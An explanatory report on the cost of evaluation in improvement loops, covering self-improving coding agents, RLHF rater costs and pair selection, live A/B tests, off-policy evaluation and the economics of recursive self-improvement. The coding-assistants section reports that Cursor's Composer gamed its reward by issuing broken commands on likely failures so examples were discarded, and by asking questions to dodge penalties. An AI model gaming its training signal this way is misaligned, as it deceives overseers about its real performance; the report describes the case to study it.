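In one case, a version of the agent reported whether a command had failed, and another could read very long outputs. The combined agent did both. Choosing the better version would have lost one of these abilities.

The two comparison methods, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), do test their candidates on tasks. All three methods started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows average success rates over three runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair problems, and 50 tasks from each of two other coding benchmarks.

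| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task evaluations in the search | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

DGM and HGM used the 60 Pro tasks to guide their searches, so their scores on those tasks probably overstate their general ability. On the other two benchmarks, they hardly improved on the starting agent. ELITE did improve on it, but beat HGM by only about four tasks out of 50 on one benchmark and two out of 50 on the other.

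The theory of acceptance rules suggests that skipping the evaluation makes sense when the average candidate is better than the incumbent. The Bayes threshold is then below zero, so the loop should accept even a candidate that scores slightly worse in a noisy test, and testing has little effect on the decision. The starting agent in the run that Ren and colleagues analysed seems to have been in this position. Six of the first seven versions solved 77% to 83% of the Pro tasks, compared with the parent's 60%, though the other solved only 3%.

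Progress then slowed. The first accepted agent solved 81.7% of the tasks, and four more accepted updates added only 5 points. Two of those updates made the agent worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites were harmful once the incumbent was good, and accepting untested changes would be much riskier then.

ELITE also improved a better starting agent. Ren and colleagues applied it to mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's success rate rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70% to 78% on Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. These results come from a single run, but they suggest that ELITE can help more than just unusually weak agents.

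ELITE uses no task evaluations, but it still depends on automatic checks. Without them, average success across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks are a proxy that can detect a broken agent but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

The language model has to make that distinction by reading the code, and evidence on how well it does so is limited. Earlier, language-model judges were no better than chance at picking the better skill from a single attempt. Here, ELITE averaged 71.8% when the model picked one of the seven candidates, compared with 76.1% when it combined them. Picking by real scores on 30 Pro tasks averaged 74.6%, with a much higher result on Pro (91.7%) and lower ones elsewhere. Each of these alternatives was run only once.

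No step in the loop measures whether a new agent solves more tasks than its parent, so the loop can't detect a decline or determine when to stop. The checks also don't cover safety, or most of the ways a working program can behave badly. And the method relies on faults that are visible in code, such as an agent ignoring error messages. A language model can't determine a battery's lifetime by reading its charging recipe.

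Someone still has to test the final agent to find out whether the run helped. Testing the first and last agents on the 60 Pro tasks takes 120 evaluations, compared with about 800 for a search guided by task scores. Testing the new agent in each of ten generations would catch each decline, but it would take up to 600 evaluations, which would eliminate most of the reduction.

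## Human judgement as the costly evaluation

Helpfulness, tact and the quality of a summary have no answer key, so the real evaluation of a chatbot's answer is often a person's opinion. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard way to improve a language model with such opinions, works as a loop.

1. The language model writes two or more answers to a prompt.
2. A person, called a rater, picks the better of two answers.
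3. A reward model learns to give scores that predict the raters' choices.
4. The language model trains on those scores, so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.
5. The updated model writes new answers for raters to compare.

The language model is the generator, the rater's choice is the real evaluation, and the reward model is a proxy evaluator, which the language model can over-optimise. A common shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

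Step 5 matters because each model writes in its own way. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. Old comparisons therefore become less useful as the model changes, and the developer has to keep buying new ones.

### What raters cost

Lambert puts the cost of a small contract for comparisons at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers can expect to throw away more of the early batches because of poor quality.

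The price of one judgement depends mainly on the expertise it needs. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid 8.3 cents per label for people to spot hate speech in TikTok comments. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $1.30 for a comparison of two chatbot answers, based on the costs of a 2022 project, while Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives a range from $1 to more than $10. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours. At that rate, a two-hour judgement costs $1,000, the same as about 770 of the $1.30 comparisons.

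Rates for similar expertise also vary widely. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised pay for law, medicine and finance work at $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. Demand is growing quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that one supplier's annualised revenue from this work has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

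Quoted prices for human labels don't account for the labels that a developer pays for but can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. After the researchers dropped the unreliable workers, the cost came to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

### What one comparison teaches

Reward models usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

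P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A gap of zero gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance, and a gap of 4.6 gives it a 99% chance. If *p* is the chance that A is chosen, the information one choice provides about the size of the gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance that the favourite wins | Information, compared with an even choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
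| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |

When judges prefer one option 99% of the time, it takes about 25 comparisons to learn as much about the gap between the two options as a single comparison gives when the options are evenly matched.

A predicted 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first of two answers can mean either that the answers are equally good or that it is unclear which is better. Suppose ten reward models fit the past choices equally well. If all ten predict 50% for a new pair, the rater's choice won't favour any model over the others. If five predict 90% and the other five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a single choice makes one group nine times as credible as the other. The most useful pairs to show a rater are therefore those for which plausible reward models make different predictions.

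*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) adds that some disagreements don't affect which answer the model rates higher. If answer A's lead over answer B is somewhere between 1 and 5, A is better throughout that range, and another comparison is unlikely to change the verdict. A pair with a lead between −0.5 and 1 is less uncertain but more worth asking about, because either answer could be better. Methods that selected pairs whose range contained zero needed fewer labels than methods that selected pairs by the width of the range alone. The goal was to rank every pair correctly, including near-ties, which may be stricter than a developer needs.

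### Efficient exploration, step by step

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model in short cycles.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with 100 small networks on top of one large shared network scores the answers. The small networks start from different random values, so they tend to agree where past choices have settled the matter and differ elsewhere. They add less than 5% to the reward model's size.
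3. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. For each prompt, the system picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the 100 networks.
4. The rater chooses between the two answers.
5. The reward model updates on the 64 choices.
6. The language model updates on the reward model's predictions. It trains on the pairs the rater saw, on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the same prompts, and on answers to 64 further prompts that no rater sees.

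One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them could only show which wording someone preferred. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

To separate the effects of continual updating and of choosing the pairs, Asghari and colleagues compared four versions.

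| Version | Model that writes the answers | Language model updates | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original one | After all the choices are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest one | Every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | The latest one | Every 64 choices | Random two of 16 |
| Full system | The latest one | Every 64 choices | Most informative of 120 |

With the same number of choices, the other three versions all did much better than the offline one. The difference between the last two rows was also large, and it comes from choosing the pairs. The full system's reward model also has a more complex final stage, but a similar change didn't help the other versions.

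The full system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline version's performance with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both updating continually and choosing which pairs to compare, and the paper gives no separate multiple for either. At $1.30 each, 180,000 fewer comparisons would save $234,000, while the extra answers would probably cost a fraction of a cent each.

The design also needed a reward model and a small constant, called an *affirmative nudge*, added to the training signal. A language model that learned directly from the choices, without a reward model, beat the offline version but fell well short of the online one. Before the nudge is added, the signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so likely losers get a negative signal. Without the nudge, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier version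 of the model, or slowing its learning, limited the damage but gave worse results than the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million choices would achieve as much as a billion. They extrapolate this from curves fitted to the measured win rates, extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the experiment. A small error in that curve's shape could therefore greatly change the projected saving.

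In the experiment, a reward model replaced human raters. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Asghari and colleagues chose a large model so that its preferences would be complex, as people's are. But its preferences never change, and its random errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes. The same model also determined the final win rates, so learning its flaws would have counted as an improvement.

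A simulator also returns choices immediately. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 allows about 310 updates, whereas the contract Lambert describes delivers six batches. A developer would need raters who work while the training runs, or the result would be closer to the periodic version.

### When random pairs do nearly as well

Choosing which pairs to compare does not always help. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and tested ways of choosing two answers for a language model to judge. They then used each set of comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in points, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

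| How the method chose the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that could each be the best (two methods) | 2.3 and 1.6 | 22.4 and 23.0 |
| One answer predicted to be good and one predicted to be bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 answers | 11.1 | 31.8 |
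| Large Qwen model against a small one, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, no method in the second and third rows beat random choice on either measure. The two methods designed to find large gaps clearly beat random choice. Fine-tuned models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by these methods were better than those trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match those trained on the full set without active selection.

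The rule in the second row failed in fine-tuning, although it resembles the one that worked for Asghari and colleagues. DPO trains the language model on the same two answers that the judge compared, so the model has little to imitate or avoid if both are about equally good. Asghari and colleagues' system asks about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then also trains the language model on the answers that score highest and lowest. The best pair to ask about can therefore differ from the best pair to train on.

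The method in the last row always assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it uses no judgements, yet it had the highest average fine-tuning score. It did far worse at training reward models, and its fine-tuning results fell sharply with two alternatives to DPO. In the DPO results, a reliable gap in quality between answers may have mattered more than the judge's opinion of any particular answer.

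Looking for large gaps doesn't always work either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts with the least predictable answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap. The experiments fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons from AI judges during training. The rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. All the answers came from the model in training, so they probably varied less than answers from 30 different models would, leaving less to gain from choosing pairs carefully.

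The rule did protect one fragile model. When Gemma-2B was trained on randomly selected pairs to avoid harmful answers, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With pairs chosen by the rule, they hardly changed. The averages reflect collapses in some of the random runs, so here the rule helped more by preventing collapses than by speeding up learning.

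Other results are more favourable. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found that a Swiss tournament, which usually pairs contestants with similar records, beat the alternatives on small budgets when it also chose pairs by how much information they were expected to provide. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reward the language model for exploring kinds of answers that past comparisons hardly cover, and report consistent gains over other exploration methods.

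### Raters who disagree, or contradict themselves

Choosing better questions doesn't make raters' judgements more reliable. Two researchers on Banerjee and colleagues' team each judged the same 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80% of the answer pairs and 60% of the summary pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If every pair has one right answer and the raters err independently, these figures imply error rates of about 11% and 28%. A majority vote of five to seven raters would then be needed on a summary to match the accuracy of one rater on helpfulness. The sample is small, so these rates are rough.

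Voting works only if the errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in two public datasets where the same person had rated similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, 20% of the near-identical pairs had ratings at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the other, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 29% of the ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

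The less consistent half of the raters also judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Hiring more raters of the same mix would not remove this shift. Screening out inconsistent raters in advance would be difficult, because background and personality hardly predicted who they would be. A developer can identify them by repeating some questions, but this uses up part of the budget. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether excluding these raters produces a better reward model.

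*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which some disagreement reflects ambiguous questions or differences in values rather than error, and pooling the judgements hides these causes. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, more comparisons will measure the split more precisely, but a model trained on a single score will still give everyone short answers.

### Mistakes that raters share

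Raters can also agree on a wrong judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for longer answers among the common errors in comparison data. Lambert adds that raters favour answers that flatter the user's beliefs and tend to judge an answer by its opening words.

Choosing questions by uncertainty offers little protection against such errors. If every rater misses the same mistake, their choices are consistent, so the 100 networks in a system like Asghari and colleagues' learn to make similar predictions. The system counts that agreement as low uncertainty and selects other questions for the raters. Finding the mistake requires a better-qualified rater, a fact-check or a test of the answer in use.

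Asghari and colleagues expect comparing AI answers to become too difficult for people as the answers grow more complex. They suggest that an AI could explain why one answer is better, leaving the rater to check the explanation. This might make each judgement more informative, but the rater would still have to notice when a persuasive explanation was wrong.

### Spending the same money on AI labels

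A developer can also replace the rater with a language model. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic comparison costs 1 to 2 cents, including writing the answers. For $100, a developer can get 76 human comparisons or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones about helpfulness. The researchers trained three models on each kind of data at matched budgets.

With budgets of $100 to $1,000, human data never beat synthetic data on helpfulness. The synthetic results levelled off within a few hundred dollars, while the human results kept improving. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 human comparisons, two of the three models beat their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two sources was generally worse than using the better one alone. A language model judged all these results, which may have favoured the models trained on another language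 model's choices. Human datasets also varied in quality, and one widely used dataset did much worse than another.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. This fits the two curves, because more data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that the bias in human data isn't always low.

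Human and AI labels may work better together if people handle only part of the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) recommends buying a limited set of human labels first, then using them to guide a language model as it labels similar pairs. The model's labels often cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as human ones. The developer then adds machine-labelled data until another million pairs brings too little improvement. Lambert also describes research in which the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the others to AI. The average human label would then cost more than today's prices suggest, since hard comparisons take longer and need more expertise.

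## Live deployment as the costly evaluation

A company usually wants to know whether a change leads people to buy more, stay longer or get more work done. Paid raters can only say which of two answers they prefer, so the real evaluation is an A/B test on live users.

### What limits a live test

Even a large company can run short of users. Consider an example from Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*. In an online shop, 5% of visitors buy something and the average purchase is $25, so the average visitor spends $1.25. Spending per visitor has a standard deviation of $6. By the earlier resolution formula, a test needs about 16σ²/δ² visitors for each version, where δ is the improvement to detect. A change that raises spending by 0.5% adds $0.00625 per visitor, so the test needs

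16 × 6² / 0.00625² ≈ 14.7 million visitors per version.

Detecting a 5% improvement would need only 147,456 users per version. Detecting a 0.02% improvement, worth $10 million a year to a company with $50 billion in revenue, would need 9.2 billion users per version, more than the world's population.

Results also take time. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay in measuring user satisfaction at YouTube at days or weeks. Quick measures can differ from slow ones. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that when Google tested a coding model fine-tuned for its own engineers, they accepted 4.5% more of the model's code, but the share of code that survived rose by 16.8%. Running a test for longer adds fewer users than one might expect, because many of the later visitors have already taken part, and Larsen and colleagues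 advise against longer tests as a general remedy.

The usual analysis also assumes that one user's behaviour doesn't depend on which version other users have. Suppose a ride-hailing company gives half its riders a better app, and they book cars that the other riders would have taken. The test shows a gap in trips between the groups even if the total stays the same.

Most candidates are not improvements. Larsen and colleagues report that more than half of ideas generally fail to produce a meaningful gain, and that in some fields 90% or more fail. Companies limit the size of tests partly to protect users from worse versions (Yang, Ham and Jasin, 2026, *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*).

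### Adjusting for behaviour before the test

Some people spend more than others whichever version they see. If the company knows what each person spent before the test, it can remove the predictable part of that difference. The standard method, CUPED, replaces each person's result *Y* with

*Y*\* = *Y* − θ(*X* − μ), where θ = Cov(*Y*, *X*)/Var(*X*).

Here *X* is usually the same measure from an earlier period, and μ is its average. The variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of users needed by 25%, and a correlation of 0.7 by 49%. In the shop example, a correlation of 0.7 would cut the number of visitors needed per version from 14.7 million to 7.5 million.

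The method needs records from before the test, so it can't help with new visitors. It also helps little when past behaviour doesn't predict behaviour during the test well, as may be the case in a shop where most people buy nothing in a given week.

### Testing several changes on the same users

If a company with a million users divides them equally among separate tests of ten changes, each test has 100,000 users. If every user instead takes part in all ten tests, with a separate random assignment in each, every test has a million users. The other nine changes are about equally common among users with and without the change being tested, so their effects largely cancel. A *factorial* test uses the same principle and analyses the combinations together. Larsen and colleagues note that users of large products may be in hundreds of tests at once.

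Testing several changes at once in a factorial test works well if their effects roughly add up. Suppose two changes to a checkout page each raise sales by 1% alone but by only 0.5% together. The test would show an average effect of 0.25% for each, because each change raises sales by 1% among users without the other change and lowers them by 0.5% among users with it. A company that looked only at those averages would adopt both changes and gain 0.5%, when either alone would have gained 1%. Comparing the four combinations reveals the mistake, but measuring how much one change alters the other's effect takes four times as many users as measuring an average effect with the same precision.

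Some changes can't overlap, such as two that set the same parameter to different values. Improvement loops are prone to this conflict because they often propose many variations on one component.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which video to show a user. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records from the old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, without exposing anyone to it. The basic method is *inverse-propensity weighting*:

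estimated value = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ · π_new(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ).

In record *i*, *x*ᵢ is the situation, *a*ᵢ is the action the old policy took, and *r*ᵢ is the result. The fraction is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely to take it, the record counts double.

Suppose the old policy showed option A 99% of the time and option B 1% of the time, and left 100,000 records. The table shows roughly how many live observations of the new policy would be as informative as those records.

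| How often the new policy shows B | Weight on each record of B | Equivalent live observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 99,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 55,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 4,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

In the last row, 99,000 of the records have a weight of zero, and the estimate depends entirely on the other 1,000.

The problem is worse for an agent that makes a series of choices, because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two actions at each step, and the new one chooses one of them 75% of the time. Each step then divides the effective sample size by 1.25. For 100,000 recorded sessions, the effective sample size falls to about 1,150 after 20 steps and to one or two after 50.

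The method also requires that the old policy chose partly at random, that the company recorded the probability of each choice, and that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take. It can therefore evaluate a new ranking of existing videos, but not a feature that no user has seen.

Like raters' comparisons, users' responses go out of date when the model changes, so the software company Cursor deploys every version of its code-suggestion model to collect new responses. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

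### Releasing in stages

A *staged release* gives the candidate to a small share of users, then enlarges that share if no measure crosses a preset limit. Suppose a product has 10 million users with one session each, and a candidate raises the share of failed sessions from 1% to 3%. A test on half the users would cause 100,000 extra failures. A first stage with 1% of users would cause 2,000, which is more than enough to detect the fault.

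Staged release mainly reduces harm. A comparison of 100,000 users on each version can reliably detect a rise in failures from 1% to about 1.12%, but smaller increases may go unnoticed. The method also works only if the harm appears during the stage and ends when the company withdraws the candidate. If the company checks the results continually, it needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks, such as an anytime-valid test.

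### Agents that improve recommender systems

*AgentX* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is the most detailed account of live tests in an AI-driven loop. Its agents propose changes to the recommender system, write the code, run the live tests and record the results for later proposals. People review the proposals. The first column of the table below covers three weeks of changes to recommendation strategy, and the second a separate study of new model designs.

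| | Strategy changes | Model designs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 374 | 214 |
| Tested live | 100 (27%) | 22 (10%) |
| Good enough for full release | 10 | 2 |
| Reported gain | 0.561% more time in the app | 0.865% more time watching live streams |

The app-time gain came from eight of the ten strategy changes. The other two concerned local services and brought in over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

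Of the 268 strategy proposals that failed review, about 173 (64.7%) conflicted with the test platform, usually because another experiment was already using the parameter they would have changed. That is more than the number of proposals tested. Only 1.2% failed because the idea was weak or risky. Space for live tests was therefore scarcer than acceptable ideas, although checking for conflicts earlier could have steered the generator toward free parameters.

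Each agent worker ran 12 experiments at a time, compared with 1.5 for a human engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much app-time gain per week. With eight times as many experiments running, each yielded less than half as much gain per week as an engineer's. This is worthwhile if traffic is plentiful, but not if the agents' tests displace the engineers'. The winner's curse may also inflate the total gain, because the ten successes were selected from 100 tests. At the conventional significance level, 100 useless changes would produce two or three apparent improvements.

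In YouTube's system, one agent proposes and trains models every day and scores them on recorded data. Another ranks the candidates, sends the best few to live tests and ends tests that look unpromising. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 under the manual process, and its language-model calls cost about $20,000 over six months. Wang and colleagues report nine changes, six of which measurably improved the main site-wide metric, by 0.03% to 0.08% each. One of the six came from tuning four numbers in the training reward. The system had no offline score to guide this search, so it relied on live tests alone and found a good setting in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months.

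*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed offline evaluations and nine launches with positive live results at the Chinese company NetEase. Engineers chose which candidates to test live, and the records don't link those candidates to the offline evaluations, so nobody can calculate the success rate. An offline score from a single run could also change the version that later candidates built on, so lucky results could accumulate before any live test.

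Short live tests can make a loop look faster than it is. The system in *A/B Agent* (2026) tested five strategies one after another in eight days, using 10% of an e-commerce platform's traffic. The fifth strategy raised sales by 4.8% (95% interval 2.4% to 7.3%), compared with 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%) for a strategy that experts had tuned over 14 days. The difference is about 1.1 times its standard error, so the agent's strategy may be no better. Tests of one or two days also miss differences between weekdays and weekends.

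### Coding assistants that learn from users

Coding assistants get feedback much sooner, because a programmer usually accepts or rejects a suggestion right away. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day. After training on users' responses, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Total accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

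Cursor also updates Composer, its coding agent, from live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a new version can reach users every five hours, after passing offline tests. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The generator is a training step that adjusts the model's weights, so the loop doesn't produce a list of separate proposals as Kuaishou's does.

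A model trained on feedback from real users can still exploit a proxy, because a program has to convert their behaviour into a reward. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded examples containing them. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both habits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, with each response covering a complete piece of work.

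Cursor also tests changes to the agent's harness live. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe trying a more expensive model for summarising earlier conversation. The idea seemed promising, but the live test showed a negligible difference in quality, and the team dropped it.

### Simulated users as a filter

A company can also use language models to simulate its customers and send only the promising candidates to a live test. Hut and Masoero (2026) tried such a simulation on 67 past marketing tests at Amazon in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* For each test, 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real one, saw both versions, and the model predicted whether they would click.

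The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests, with a standard error of 6 points, compared with 57% for always predicting an improvement. Repeating the real test would have given the same direction only 69% of the time, because the original results were noisy. Hut and Masoero don't consider the simulation's score clear evidence of predictive skill, because it tended to predict improvements. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. A correction based on customers' behaviour before the test cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 of the tests, but shrinking an exaggerated effect doesn't usually correct its direction.

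Another Amazon team, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), reports better results in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. Their simulated customers predicted the right direction in 75% of 20 tests on clicks and 80% of 20 tests on subscriptions. The team had excluded tests with unclear outcomes, which are common in practice. The 75% on clicks came from asking simulated customers to rate both versions side by side, while three other question formats scored 40% to 45%. The team chose the best format using the same tests, so accuracy on new tests would probably be lower.

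High correlations can hide weak predictions of individual results. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) re-examines GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. Over 156 comparisons, the predictions correlated at 0.81 with the human results. But only 16 of these predictions passed an accuracy check in cases where predicting no effect would have failed. Noise alone would have produced fewer than two, so GPT-4 did have some predictive ability.

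Simulated users also behave differently from real people in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. A filter that relies on such simulations could reject changes that help the people it represents poorly, a risk that Hut and Masoero also raise.

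As with other proxies, an imperfect filter can reduce the number of live tests. Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and the filter classifies both good and bad ones correctly 75% of the time. Of 1,000 candidates, it passes 75 good ones and 225 bad ones, so the company needs four live tests per good candidate instead of ten. With 60% accuracy, it needs seven. The filter also discards 25% of the good candidates at 75% accuracy and 40% at 60% accuracy.

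In *A/B Agent*, a language model judged written descriptions of strategies instead of role-playing customers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with live results, and it scored a successful strategy above an unsuccessful one 87% of the time. Hut and Masoero also mention a safer way to use predictions, by including them in the analysis of a real test, much as CUPED uses earlier behaviour. Poor predictions then do little harm, because real users still determine the result.

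### Rare and irreversible harms

A short trial provides little evidence about rare failures. If a candidate completes *n* independent sessions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean sessions, the candidate could still fail once in every 3,300. Such a trial would miss a fault that affects one session in 100,000 90% of the time. If the candidate were then deployed to a product with 400 million sessions a day, the fault would occur 4,000 times a day.

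Comparing two versions takes even more data. Detecting that a candidate has doubled a failure rate from one to two per million takes about 24 million sessions on each version. Adjusting for earlier behaviour would hardly help, since it seldom predicts such failures. A fast loop also accumulates risk with each change it adopts. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious hidden fault, 100 changes have almost a 10% chance of introducing at least one.

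The risk of irreversible harm lowers the value of a live test. A trial with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss has an expected cost of $100,000, so it isn't worth running if it could gain at most $50,000. Staged release reduces this cost only if the chance of the loss depends on how many people take part. If a single failure could kill someone or expose private records, even the first stage may be too dangerous.

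Kuaishou's safety rules show why such harms need separate treatment. The system combines several business measures into one score, so a small decline in one of them doesn't automatically stop a test. A severe decline blocks the change, while a moderate one sends the change to a person, who may approve it if the gain is large enough. This prevents many false alarms and suits harms that the company can measure and reverse. But the risk of a rare disaster would barely affect an average before the disaster happened, and a gain in viewing time couldn't undo the damage.

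For such candidates, the evidence has to come from tests that can't cause the harm. A company can run a coding agent on a copy of a database, or have the agent propose actions that a person must approve. The person has to spend time reviewing every action and may still miss a rare fault. Testers can also create dangerous situations in a simulation, which produces many more failures per session than ordinary use does. The results are reliable only if the simulated situations resemble real ones, and the company can't run the live test that would confirm them.

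## AI research as the loop: training experiments and the pace of self-improvement

An AI developer looking for better ways to train models runs a loop like those in earlier sections. Each idea for an architecture, data mixture or training recipe is a candidate, and the real evaluation is a training run at the size the developer intends to use. These runs use a large share of the developer's resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training runs for its products.

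A language model produced by this loop can also become its generator, because a better model can propose better ideas for the next one. People call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people apply the term to any such feedback, while Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. How strong the feedback can get depends partly on how much testing each improvement needs.

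### A speed limit for a five-day cycle

Suppose one research cycle takes a day to propose and code an idea, and four days to test it.

| Change | Length of cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 1 |
| Instant proposals | 4 days | 1.25 times |
| Testing takes half as long | 3 days | 1.67 times |
| Both | 2 days | 2.5 times |

If testing takes a share *t* of the cycle, generating proposals faster can speed up the cycle by a factor of at most 1/*t*. Here *t* is 0.8, so the limit is 1.25, even if proposals are generated instantly.

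This limit applies only to the number of cycles, and a better generator can still raise the gain from each one. The debate about self-improvement is largely about the extent to which better thinking can raise the gain from each test or allow shorter tests.

### Research output from labour and compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a process with two inputs. One is cognitive labour *L*, from people or AI, and the other is compute for experiments *C*. Research effort *F* is

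*F* = [γ·*C*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

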